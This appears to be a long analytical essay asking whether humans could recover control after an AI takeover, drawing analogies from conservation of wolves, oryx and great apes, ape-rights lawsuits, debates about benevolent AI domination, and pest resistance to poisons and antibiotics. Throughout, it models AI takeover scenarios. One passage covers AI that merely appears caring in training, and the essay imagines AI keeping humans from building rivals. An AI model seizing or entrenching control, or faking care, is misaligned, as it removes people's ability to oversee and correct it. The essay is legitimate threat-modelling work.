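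The Arabian oryx depended on people even more. Hunters shot the last wild one in 1972, according to Scientific American's *Arabian Oryx Makes History as First Species to Be Upgraded*, and the species survived only because zoos and private collections had kept some. Oman released captive-bred animals from 1982, and by 1996 its herd had reached about 450. Poachers then took so many that only about 65 remained in 2007, when the government cut the oryx sanctuary by 90 percent to look for oil. Other releases went better. More than 1,200 mature oryx now live wild in four countries, as Hooray News reported, and the species is no longer listed as threatened.

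The whales, wolves and bison rebounded because people stopped killing so many of them, but the animals could not make people stop and cannot prevent them from starting again. Wolves cannot bring a case themselves, though conservation groups do go to court on their behalf. Those lawsuits somewhat resemble an enforceable right, but Congress blocked them in 2011 with a few lines in a budget bill. Protection granted by people has still done these animals a great deal of good, and it has lasted longest where people had little to gain from ending it.

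Protection can also fail without anyone withdrawing it. Antarctic fur seals had recovered strongly after sealers nearly exterminated them, but they fell from about 2,187,000 mature animals in 1999 to 944,000 in 2025, according to IUCN NL. Warmer seas have pushed krill, the seals' main food, into deeper water, and the seals also compete for krill with the recovering whales. The ban on killing seals is still in force, but it doesn't protect them from losing their food.

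### Whether being ignored is safe

One optimistic argument about AI starts from the fact that most relations between species end in neither conquest nor extermination, so mammoths and wolves may be the wrong animals to look at. Some relations benefit both sides. Bees pollinate crops, so people who understand pollination have a reason to keep bees alive. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves wander near their young, apparently because the wolves catch rodents there and may keep other predators away. Other species avoid each other because fighting would do them more harm than good, much as swimmers avoid jellyfish. Most often the stronger species ignores the weaker one, as people ignore plankton. If AI systems followed the same pattern, they would probably trade with humans, avoid them or ignore them.

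Optimists also argue that even if AI were far more capable than any animal, this wouldn't by itself favour destruction, because greater capability makes it easier to avoid a rival or work with it as well as to destroy it. Greater capability could even make trade easier. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in 2023 that people don't hire ants to clean or inspect narrow pipes because nobody can explain the job to an ant. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other.

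The ability to communicate would give humans a real advantage over every other species, but the argument is weak in how it counts cases. Most species are small and live where people have little reason to go, so they were never in competition with humans, and their survival is weak evidence about ours. Humans use land, water and electricity that AI systems might want, and could build rival AI systems. A closer comparison is with animals that got in people's way or were worth hunting. Of the 57 species of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more, 46 (81 percent) are extinct. This comparison is probably too harsh, since these animals couldn't bargain and a powerful AI might get its energy elsewhere, but it shows how much the answer depends on which species are counted.

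Being ignored is safe only while the stronger party wants nothing that the weaker one needs, and that can change quickly. Until 1977 nobody knew that animals lived around hot springs on the deep-sea floor, and now mining companies want the metals there. In TaiwanPlus' *IUCN Warns Nearly 50,000 Species Face Extinction*, the IUCN expert Chen Chong explains that each of these vents is smaller than a football field and that mining would throw up huge plumes of sediment, which could destroy the whole community. Freshwater snails and mussels are already threatened, in part by people who take the water they live in, mostly without thinking about them. The first global assessment covered 5,586 species and found 44 percent threatened. Nitnaware (2026), in *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*, lists drought and water extraction among the causes.

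Avoidance is also more fragile than it looks, because it often depends on the weaker side's ability to hurt the stronger one in a fight. A criminal gang leaves its rival alone partly because the rival shoots back. As the intelligence gap widens, the weaker side can do less harm, so one of the main reasons for avoiding it disappears and the balance shifts toward fighting. Wolves are a mixed case. Modern electric fences make it cheaper to live alongside wolves, but ranchers had cheap poison first and used it against them.

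Being useful protects a species only while it is hard to replace. Bees are the optimists' best example, and people do look after honeybees, trucking hives across the United States every winter to pollinate California's almonds. The rusty patched bumblebee also pollinates crops, but other bees could do its work, and it has disappeared from almost 90 percent of its former range. AI systems good enough to rule humans might replace human workers fairly easily.

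Even if the optimists are right about how often conflict ends badly, their argument is mainly about the chance of takeover or extinction. It doesn't explain how humans could regain control after a takeover.

### Survival without control

On a gloomier view, humans would probably survive AI rule but never regain control. Many of the species that people are now losing are hard to save because they need land that someone else wants. AI systems that could use resources beyond the Earth might give up very little by leaving humans the planet, since it catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A slight concern for people, left over from training on human writing or from partly successful safety work, might then be enough for the systems to do so. As Miller argued, the systems would also have little reason to exploit people. But they could lose a great deal by sharing control of everything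 beyond the Earth, so they would keep humans from ever competing for it.

People let Yellowstone's bison mostly run their own lives inside the park, but send them back or kill them when they leave in large numbers. The park covers about a tenth of 1 percent of the United States, so setting it aside is a small sacrifice for Americans.

The hopeful half of this view requires an AI to care about humans at least a little, even if sparing them would take few of its resources. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2024 that the fraction of the sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, comes to about $77, and that Arnault will not send $77 to everyone who asks. Humans care a little about wildlife. In 2019 they spent around $130 billion on protecting nature, or about 0.15 percent of the world's economic output. Such spending has saved some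 species, but many more are declining. Mild concern from an AI might save humans too, but their record with wildlife isn't good enough to count on that.

The claim that humans would stay out of power has much better support. People have changed their minds about wild animals many times, in the wolf's case within a few decades, and each change affected how many animals they would tolerate and where. They have never given a species the means to stop them from changing their minds again. AI systems that spared humans because doing so took few resources would have an even stronger reason to withhold those means, because humans, unlike bison, could use them to build a competitor.

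## Great apes: protection, legal claims and dependence on goodwill

If being like humans helped a species to hold its own against them, the great apes should have done better than wolves or bison. Humans share 98.8 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and bonobos, according to State of the Apes' *Apes Overview*. Great apes make tools and plan ahead, and some have had human lawyers sue on their behalf. Yet every great ape species except humans is Endangered or Critically Endangered, as GRASP and IUCN reported to the secretariat of the treaty on wildlife trade. (GRASP is the United Nations' partnership for ape conservation.)

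### How many are left

Most of the figures below come from State of the Apes, which used surveys up to about 2019. The newer figure for Grauer's gorilla, which lives only in eastern Congo, comes from Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026).

| Great ape | Wild population | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 300,000 to 670,000 | Falling |
| Bonobo | At least 15,000 to 20,000 | Falling |
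| Western gorilla | About 362,000 | Falling |
| Grauer's gorilla | Under 7,000 | Falling |
| Mountain gorilla | At least 1,063 | Rising |
| Bornean orangutan | About 100,000 | Falling |
| Sumatran orangutan | Under 14,000 | Falling |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Under 800 | Falling |

These numbers are rough because surveyors mostly count nests and dung. Estimates for western chimpanzees alone run from 17,600 to 96,700. The figures for all the great apes add up to around a million animals, or about one for every 8,000 people.

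Trends in great ape populations are clearer than their total numbers. Berggorilla's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* found that 13 of the 14 great ape subspecies were declining, with the mountain gorilla the only exception. The western chimpanzee population fell by 80 percent between 1990 and 2014. People hunt apes for meat, clear their forests and infect them with human diseases. Killing or capturing great apes is illegal in every country where they live in the wild, but enforcement is weak.

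Great apes also breed too slowly to make up for these losses. An orangutan gives birth about once every eight years, whereas a feral sow can have two litters in a single year. Sustained extra losses of just over 1 percent a year would wipe out the Tapanuli orangutan, which survives only in three isolated populations in Sumatra. In *Extreme rainfall further endangers the world’s rarest great ape*, Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues (2026) estimated that landslides killed about 58 of them in November 2025, roughly a tenth of the largest population. Their estimate ranges from 18 to 120 and assumes that every orangutan in a landslide's path died. The Indonesian government then temporarily halted mining, oil palm and hydropower projects in the area.

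### Why there are more mountain gorillas

Fewer than 620 mountain gorillas remained in the 1980s. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* puts the current total at 1,063, adding 604 counted in the Virunga volcanoes in 2015–16 to at least 459 counted in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest in 2018. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan official said preliminary results from a newer census show further growth.

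Part of the increase in Bwindi may come from better counting, because earlier searches missed many groups, according to a researcher's article in The Conversation. The growth in the Virungas is more certain, and there is good evidence about its cause. In 2011 the primatologist Martha Robbins and colleagues compared gorillas there that were used to people with gorillas that were not. Rangers followed the gorillas that were used to people every day, and vets treated them for injuries and disease. These gorillas increased by about 4 percent a year, while the others declined by 0.7 percent, although both lived in the same protected forest. The study was not randomized, so other differences may have contributed, but the researchers calculated that veterinary care alone could account for up to 40 percent of the gap.

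Tourists pay for much of this. An hour with a gorilla family costs a foreign visitor $1,500 in Rwanda and $800 in Uganda. Communities near the gorillas in Uganda have a reason to want them alive because they receive a share of the revenue. The Observer's *Gorilla tourism quietly rebuilding communities around Bwindi* (2026) describes the jobs and infrastructure that have followed.

Tourism also brings people close enough to infect the gorillas. AllAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) covered an assessment that found gaps in how Uganda and Rwanda enforce their visitor rules. Tourism income can also disappear, as it did when the pandemic stopped gorilla tourism in 2020. Poaching rose, and that June a hunter speared Rafiki, the silverback of one of Bwindi's best-known families. Bwindi's gorilla population is growing, but its forest is not, according to ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to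 keep people out* (2026).

Grauer's gorilla belongs to the same species as the mountain gorilla and is presumably just as intelligent, but its population has fallen by about 60 percent in twenty years. Armed groups control many of the mines in its range, and miners eat bushmeat. In two community-run reserves, where protection continued through the fighting, its numbers have stayed roughly stable. Human actions therefore explain most of the difference in how the gorillas have fared, and their own abilities explain almost none of it. Senckenberg warns that the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse if people stopped protecting them.

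### Apes and elephants in court

Since 2013, lawyers in several countries have tried to turn this kind of protection into rights. They usually use habeas corpus, an old procedure that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Someone else can start it when the prisoner can't, so it suits apes.

Two of the successes came in Argentina. Sandra, an orangutan, had lived in the Buenos Aires zoo for twenty years when AFADA, a group of animal-rights lawyers, asked the courts in 2014 to send her to a sanctuary. A federal appeals court wrote, with very little reasoning, that Sandra was a subject of rights, and passed the case to the city's courts. The ruling did not free her, though many newspapers reported that it had. In 2015 a city judge, Elena Liberatori, held that Sandra was a "non-human person" because she was sentient, and ordered the city to improve her living conditions. She moved to a sanctuary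 in Florida in 2019.

AFADA won a clearer victory for Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a concrete enclosure in Mendoza after her two companions died. In 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted habeas corpus and ordered Cecilia's transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. The judge reasoned that a chimpanzee, unlike a car or a book, is not a thing and so can have rights of its own. But the ruling also relied on the community's collective right to preserve its natural heritage, a right that belongs to people.

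American courts have been much less receptive. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, filed habeas corpus petitions in New York for two privately owned chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, asking that each be moved to a sanctuary. Tommy lived in a cage on a used-trailer lot. An appeals court rejected his case in 2014 because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, and in its view rights come with duties. The court said this reasoning did not exclude babies, because humans as a group can bear duties. A different court rejected Kiko's case in 2015 on narrower grounds, because habeas corpus is a way to end unlawful detention and his lawyers sought only to have him detained somewhere better. New York's highest court declined to hear either case in 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that decision but wrote that a chimpanzee is plainly more than a thing and that the courts would eventually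 have to face the issue.

Four years later, the same court considered the question in the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, and ruled against her five to two. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and worried that extending it to animals would disrupt farming, pet ownership and medical research. The dissenters replied that judges had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

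In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a petition on behalf of five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The court reasoned that the state's habeas corpus statute covers persons, and that an elephant is not a person, however impressive it may be. The elephants therefore lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case. That October the Michigan Court of Appeals reached much the same result for seven chimpanzees at a private zoo.

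Ecuador has gone furthest in granting animals legal rights. Its constitution has recognised rights of nature since 2008, and in 2022 its Constitutional Court held that these rights extend to individual wild animals. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey whom a librarian had kept at home for eighteen years. Officials took her to a zoo, where she died within a month, before the librarian filed a petition for her return.

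Captive chimpanzees in the United States gained far more from officials than from judges. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary, largely because scientists had other methods. As with whaling, people stopped when doing so required little sacrifice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided in 2013 to retire most of its roughly 360 research chimpanzees and keep 50 in reserve. In 2015 the government extended endangered-species protection to captive chimpanzees, and a few months later NIH gave up the reserve too.

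### Rights that only other people can enforce

Humans brought all these cases and decided what to ask for. Nobody could find out whether Happy would have liked the sanctuary.

Great apes depend on humans to enforce their rights, much as babies and adults in comas depend on other people. It would be strange to conclude that the rights of these humans are merely favours, but they have a protection that apes lack, because the people who act for them belong to the same group. Everyone who acts for a baby was once a baby, most babies grow up to be able to sue, and humans as a whole can defend the rules that protect their young. Apes will never be judges in their own cases, and if humans lost interest in ape rights, no ape would be in a position to object.

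A right that only humans can enforce is still protection granted by humans, but it can be much sturdier than an owner's kindness. Once the judge had ruled, Cecilia's zoo could not simply change its mind. To take away the rights that Ecuador's court gave wild animals, someone would have to amend the constitution or persuade the court to reverse itself, which is much harder than cancelling a ranger's salary. Some legal protections are easier to remove, however. Congress needed only a few lines in a budget bill to overrule the wolves' defenders.

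Unlike the apes, the Batwa, a people who lived in Bwindi's forest long before it was a park, could decide for themselves that they had been wronged and act on it. Uganda evicted them in 1991, partly to protect the gorillas, which have since had better medical care than many Batwa. The Batwa organised and sued, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state had wronged them by taking their land without compensation. The state appealed, and the ruling did not itself give them back the forest.

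Like the Batwa, and unlike the apes, humans under AI rule could describe their interests and argue for them. Whether argument could win them freedom depends on how it has worked between humans. A court's ruling protects the weaker party only if somebody can make the stronger one obey it. The Ugandan state answers to voters, donors and other states, but a ruling AI system might not answer to anyone.

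### Sparrow's objection to a kind master

Some people would be content to be well looked after by intelligent machines. In 2015 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, looked forward to humans becoming their family pets. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was gloomier. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as saying, "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back," and adding that, if we were lucky, they might keep us as pets.

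The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argued that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster. The argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that has nothing to do with the American party. On the more familiar view, people are free when nobody stops them from doing what they want. Republicans think this is too weak. In the version that Sparrow takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it has

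1. the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces whoever interferes to be guided by the interests of those affected, as they see them. As in Bales's account of domination, the power to interfere this way is enough to dominate someone, even if it is never used. A dog allowed to roam the house is therefore unfree, however fond its owner is of it, because the owner could confine it at any time. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent AI that adored humans would still dominate them.

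Sparrow considers several ways humans might remain free under a superintelligent AI. The AI might consult people before acting, but a government that consults its citizens is compatible with their freedom only because they can ultimately remove it, and humans could not remove a superintelligence. Even if the AI were certain never to want to harm anyone, Sparrow argues, people would not be free, because it could still harm them if it did want to. Freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and points out that they might lock in a mistaken idea of those interests.

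He also expects domination to show in how people behave. Citizens who are secure from one another can look each other in the eye. People who live at someone's mercy learn to please that person, much as employees learn to please a moody boss.

### Would secure comfort be enough?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replied to Sparrow that being dominated might not be so bad. A perfectly good God would also have the power to interfere in human choices, and humans could not control that power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that no such God exists, but many people hope that one does.

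Luck also imagines that technology from a friendly AI makes humanity decadent and fearful, and that humanity then decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could never act against human wishes would have to let this happen, so it seems better to have built one that could overrule humans and would stop them. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with being stopped for the right reasons.

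This refutes the claim that domination is always the worst thing at stake, since welfare matters too. A chimpanzee in a good sanctuary has food and veterinary care, while a free one in West Africa may lose its mother to a hunter, and it is hard to insist the free one is better off. A parent whose child has an incurable disease might reasonably give up much political independence for a cure.

But Luck's case works because the example stipulates that the AI is right. In practice, people would have to judge that beforehand, and if they judged wrongly or the system later changed, they would have no way to correct it. The power to resist is valuable partly because it protects people who have misplaced their trust. Luck is not particularly confident that a real AI would deserve that trust.

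The best answer to Sparrow, in principle, is that institutions could bind the stronger party. Luck cites the political theorists Samuel Arnold and John Harris, who define power as arbitrary when no effective rules reliably give the weaker party control over its use. An AI held to such rules would not dominate anyone, however powerful it was.

It is unclear who would hold the AI to the rules. If humans could, they would have standing, and AI rule would have ended or never begun. If other AI systems did, humans would depend on those systems instead, though that might still be much better than having a single master. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI systems might respect human property because they would need the same laws to settle disputes among themselves. Robbing humans would then weaken rules that all the AI systems relied on. The argument is reasonable, but the animal record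 provides no test of it, because no animal has ever owned property under the laws humans use with each other. However, human legal systems have often protected some people's property but not others', so AI systems might be able to exclude humans without much damage to the rest of the law.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that the only model of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Fortune, 2025). He urged developers to stop trying to dominate AI and to give it something like maternal instincts.

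The newborn is a good example. It cannot walk or hold up its head, yet it can get an exhausted adult out of bed four times a night without threats or bargaining, and its mother usually isn't waiting for a chance to escape. If an AI cared about people in this way, it would use its intelligence to help them.

Natural selection made mothers responsive to a baby's cry. Those who responded raised more infants, who inherited the tendency to respond. Biologists summarise the condition for such care to spread as *rB > C*, where *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, *C* is the number the giver loses, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child, *r* is one half. For an AI system and a person it is zero, so this process would never make an AI system care for people, and developers would have to instil that care in some other way.

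Once care exists, it can extend to other species. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's calls sound like a whole nest of hungry warblers. People respond to a dog's gaze partly as they do to a child's. These cases are encouraging because they show that a carer need not be related to the one it cares for. But the cuckoo exploits an instinct that evolved for the warbler's own young, and some of its hosts have evolved to throw its eggs out of the nest. An AI that came to see its concern for humans as a similar mistake might get rid of it much faster than evolution could.

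Even the instinct of human parents to care for their babies can give way when care becomes too great a burden. In Milan around 1840, parents left roughly a third of the city's newborns at the foundling home, where a great many died. Most of those parents were poor, and presumably most felt something for their children.

Hinton said he did not know how to build such an instinct technically, according to Entrepreneur. There is some reason for hope, because developers already shape AI systems' behaviour by rewarding some of it and discouraging the rest, which is loosely what natural selection did to mothers. But developers can reward only what they can observe, and a system that cares about people may look the same in training as one that has learned to appear caring. Natural selection was more reliable, because a mother who only appeared to care was likely to lose the baby. A system that did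 care would at least have a reason to stay that way, much as a loving parent would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their child.

If Hinton's proposal for a motherly AI worked, humans would be unable to dismiss the AI that cared for them. Hinton prefers a mother to an assistant for this reason. TechCentral.ie quoted him in 2026 as saying that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Sparrow objects to the proposal for the same reason. A baby can influence its mother by summoning her, but it cannot overrule her decisions about what it eats, where it lives or whether it has an operation.

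Human children eventually escape their mothers' control, and good mothers want them to. An AI with the full maternal instinct might likewise try to make humans independent of it, which would offer them more hope of recovery than people have offered gorillas. But children become independent by becoming as capable as their parents. Humans would not catch up with a superintelligent AI unless it greatly increased their abilities or gave up some of its own power, and the AI would decide whether to do either.

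## Species that humans have failed to control

People who ask whether any species has broken free of humans usually look at gorillas, wolves and cattle, which humans dominate. This choice largely determines the answer. If a species had escaped human control for good, nobody would now describe it as farmed, endangered or captive, so people would overlook it as a counterexample.

A fairer list would start with every species that people have tried to control, including rats, mosquitoes and the bacteria that cause pneumonia. Humans have put far more money and ingenuity into killing these than into killing gorillas, and most of them are thriving.

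### Rats, insects and bacteria

Around 1950, pest controllers began to poison rats with warfarin and similar drugs, which stop blood from clotting. These poisons take days to kill, so other rats don't learn to avoid the bait. But Britain had resistant brown rats by 1958, according to *Adaptative evolution of the Vkorc1 gene in Mus musculus domesticus*, and resistant rodents have since turned up across Europe and in North America, Japan and Australia. Chemists responded with stronger poisons in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* notes that the strongest of these still kill rats that resist the older ones.

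Rats are doing well despite human efforts to control them. *Distribution and frequency of Vkorc1 polymorphisms in house mice and Norway rats* cites an American survey from 2018–19 in which 12 percent of households, and 29 percent of those in Philadelphia, reported seeing rodents. In 2025 the biologist Jonathan Richardson and colleagues found rat numbers rising in at least 11 of 16 cities, CBS News reported. They relied on complaints and inspections, so part of the increase may come from people complaining more often.

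Insecticides fail in much the same way as rat poison. A spray kills most of the insects in a field, but a few survive because they have, for example, a thicker outer layer or enzymes that break the poison down. The survivors pass these traits on, and after enough spraying most of the population has them. *Symbiont-mediated mechanisms of insecticide resistance in insects* (Lv, Xia and Yan, 2026) cites counts of at least 447 resistant species in 1984 and 634 by December 2024. Those totals depend partly on how many pests researchers have tested. A more revealing measure is the useful life of a new insecticide, which has fallen from about two decades to between five and seven years.

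Sometimes resistance appears even faster. eLife's *Tracking pesticide resistance* describes how two-spotted spider mites, tiny crop-eating relatives of spiders, became resistant to a new pesticide in China. Within three years, highly resistant populations had appeared in widely separated regions. The researchers found 15 different mutations in the protein that the pesticide attacks, none of which were present in samples collected before the pesticide was used. Some of these mutations had arisen independently in several places.

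Resistant bacteria harm people most directly. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only people who would have survived if their infections had responded to drugs. Another 3.57 million people died of resistant infections that would have killed them even without resistance, for a total of 4.71 million. The paper forecasts that deaths caused by resistance will reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

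The death toll from drug resistance may be even higher. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* covers a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, in which resistance accounted for a much larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested. In November 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections reported to it for 2023 were drug-resistant, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

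Much of this failure is due to a lack of effort, though. Only 42 countries told the WHO that they were funding, carrying out and monitoring a plan against resistance. Naghavi's team estimated that better treatment of severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Deaths from resistance among children under five have fallen by more than half since 1990.

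Humans have also succeeded completely a few times. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped poisoned bait over the rat-infested parts of South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic, and by 2018 searchers could find no rats there. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, but vaccinators wiped it out by 1977. The virus infected only humans and never evolved resistance to the vaccine. Its last known stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and exist only because governments have put off destroying them.

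### The Emu War

In 1932, the Australian army failed to stop about 20,000 emus from eating farmers' wheat in Western Australia. It sent soldiers in November with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition, but the birds scattered into small groups and outran a truck with one of the guns mounted on it. The soldiers withdrew after a week, came back, and left for good in December. They claimed 986 kills, using ten rounds for each.

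The campaign against the emus shows that better weapons may not be enough when the targets are fast and scattered and the stronger side doesn't want to spend much. But the campaign used only two machine guns, and other methods followed. The government kept paying a bounty on emus, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Farmers later kept the birds out with fences. More than a century earlier, sealers and settlers had exterminated the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island without machine guns.

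### What the failures change

Rats and mosquitoes are good evidence that the more intelligent party doesn't always gain control, so they should make a forecaster less confident that AI systems would take over. They are much weaker evidence about whether humans could recover from a takeover, because these species never lost their independence to humans and so never had to regain it.

Better evidence about recovery comes from species that humans had nearly beaten. After the Second World War, DDT almost rid rich countries of bed bugs, but in the late 1990s they began to return, resistant to the sprays that had replaced DDT. When doctors first used penicillin in the early 1940s, it killed nearly every strain of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that infects wounds. By the end of the decade, most strains in some hospitals could survive the drug.

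Species that humans have failed to control are the closest that other species have come to recovery. Bed bugs live in people's homes without permission, whereas mountain gorillas live in forests only because people allow it. If standing means only the ability to survive a stronger party's attacks, bed bugs have regained some. But a pest controller can still clear any particular bedroom by heating it to about 50°C, and the bugs have no influence over what people try next. No large, slow-breeding animal has regained anything from humans by its own efforts.

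Many pests are also protected by living in or near things that people want to keep, and humans would probably lack this protection under AI rule. An antibiotic has to kill the bacteria without killing the patient, and an insecticide has to spare the crop. Helicopters cleared South Georgia of rats by dropping bait, but doing the same in Philadelphia would endanger children and dogs. An AI system does not share human biology, so it could use methods against people that would not damage it. It would need to be careful only while it still depended on people, for instance to keep its power stations running.

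### Miller's arms race

Geoffrey Miller argues in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* that an oppressed population would evolve resistance to its ruler, much as insects have evolved resistance to many insecticides. A population keeps evolving as long as it reproduces and its members differ in ways their offspring inherit. Under an oppressive ruler, individuals who are slightly better at evading or resisting control should leave more descendants. Given enough generations, the population will evolve ways to weaken the ruler's control. A ruler that cannot respond will lose control, like a cheetah that cannot adapt to gazelles' new ways of escaping. Miller asked for any plausible account of how such oppression could last more than a hundred generations.

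Human dynasties have an extra problem, since heirs do not reliably inherit the founder's talents or aims. An AI might avoid that by keeping its goals fixed, but Miller thought such an AI would be static and brittle, so its subjects would eventually find its weak points. An AI that kept changing its goals might stay ahead of its subjects, but its rule would not be permanent in the sense people fear, because its goals would not stay the same.

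Neither half of this dilemma is convincing. Methods can change while goals stay fixed. Chess programs have always been designed to win, and their play has improved enormously. Doctors have wanted to kill *Staphylococcus* since before penicillin, and have changed drugs many times to do it. An AI could likewise pursue the same goal for a thousand years and keep inventing new ways to achieve it.

A ruler's goals can also change without its subjects gaining power. Americans went from paying people to kill wolves to releasing wolves in Yellowstone, and the wolves had no more power over the second policy than over the first. If an AI stopped wanting human labour and started wanting human land, humans would be no closer to ending its rule. Miller's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that one particular kind of oppression would last than to expect humans to recover.

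Evolution favours resistance only if the resisters leave more offspring, and it can favour submission when the ruler decides who breeds. People have kept cattle for some 2,000 generations of about five years each, twenty times Miller's hundred generations, and this has made cattle easier to handle. One commenter suggested that a world government might sterilise everyone and raise children in artificial wombs, which would give it the same control over people that farmers have over cattle.

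The same commenter pointed out that multicellular bodies have controlled their cells for hundreds of millions of years, even though the cells reproduce and mutate. Some cells do escape this control and become cancers, but a cancer that kills the body usually dies with it. The comparison is loose because a body's cells share nearly all their genes, so they gain little by escaping control. Still, it shows that a population can mutate for a very long time without overthrowing the system that controls it.

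The most direct reply in the discussion was that other mammals have not evolved fast enough to make much difference to human power, and that an AI might improve so quickly that humans would have even less chance of keeping up. Miller, who had already admitted that the intuition about arms races could easily be wrong, answered "Maybe" and went back to the dilemma about fixed and changing goals.

### Why speed matters

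Whether a population can keep up with its ruler depends on how fast each of them changes. For inherited traits, biologists estimate the speed with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

Here S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the animals that go on to breed and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that passes to the offspring. R, the response, is the resulting change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

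Suppose the deer in a forest run away when a person comes within 100 metres, on average. Hunters shoot the boldest ones, and the deer that survive to breed run at an average of 110 metres, so the selection differential is 10 metres. If the heritability is 0.3, the next generation will run at an average of 103 metres. After ten generations of equally strong hunting, the average will be about 130 metres.

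The equation gives the change per generation, so species with short generations have a huge advantage. The table uses rough figures for each.

| Organism | Typical generation | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 15 hours | 6 days |
| Housefly in warm weather | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| African elephant | 25 years | 250 years |

The equation was built for animals that mate. It understates how quickly bacteria can adapt, because bacteria can also pass resistance genes directly to neighbouring cells.

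Population size matters too, because mutations arise at random and a larger population has more of them. In *E. coli*, a given letter of DNA changes about twice in every 10 billion divisions. One person's gut can hold 10 billion of these bacteria, so a useful mutation may already be there before the patient takes the first pill. In elephants the rate is closer to one in 100 million per generation, and each elephant carries two copies of most of its DNA. A given change would turn up in a herd of 2,500 about once in 20,000 generations, or half a million years. To adapt to a new threat within a human lifetime, elephants would almost certainly have to rely on genetic variants they already have.

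### The tuskless elephants of Gorongosa

During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, soldiers on both sides killed elephants in Gorongosa National Park for ivory. The park had 2,542 elephants in 1972 and 242 in 2000, a fall of about 90 percent. In *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants*, Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues (2021) used old film and recent sightings to find out which elephants had survived.

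The share of females without tusks was 18.5 percent before the war and 50.9 percent among those that survived it. The researchers simulated the population's collapse and found that chance was extremely unlikely to have produced such a large shift. They estimated that a tuskless female had been about five times as likely to survive as one with tusks. Of the females born after the war, 33 percent were tuskless, so the survivors had passed on part of the change.

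In the breeder's equation, heritability is the response to selection divided by the selection differential. Here the response was 14.5 percentage points (33 minus 18.5) and the differential was 32.4 (50.9 minus 18.5), which gives a heritability of about 0.45. This is only an approximation, because the equation works best for traits that vary by degrees, such as height, whereas tusklessness seems to depend largely on one gene on the X chromosome.

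Tusklessness saved many mothers from poachers, but the gene that causes it also appears to kill males before birth. About two-thirds of the tuskless mothers' calves were female, as one would expect if half of their sons had died.

The elephants adapted remarkably quickly for such large animals, but their position relative to humans did not improve. Tusklessness protected them because it left poachers with no ivory to sell. It would not have helped against hunters who wanted meat or farmers who wanted the land, and it gave the elephants no way to drive people off. The herd began to recover only after people had made peace and rangers had returned to guard the park. Baggaley reported in *Ivory poaching has triggered a surge in elephants born without tusks* that the herd had grown and that tusklessness had begun to decline.

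### How fast could humans adapt?

Human generations are about as long as those of elephants, so human genes would change slowly enough to give an AI ruler plenty of time to notice any inherited tendency to resist it.

Humans adapt mostly through culture and technology, which can change without anyone being born or dying. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19. Researchers designed a vaccine within days, and Britain approved one before the end of the year. Evolving resistance would have taken many generations, and far more people would have died. No other large mammal can do anything like this, so the failure of elephants and wolves to keep up with humans is weaker evidence about humans under AI rule than it first appears.

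To resist AI rule as bacteria resist antibiotics, humans would have to adapt faster than the AI. Bacteria often beat drug companies because a new antibiotic can take more than ten years to develop, and resistance can appear within a few years of its release. Under AI rule, humans would probably be the slower side, as the drug companies are. A resistance movement might need months to find a weakness, recruit people it could trust and train them to exploit it. An AI system might fix the weakness in one machine and copy the fix to all the others within hours.

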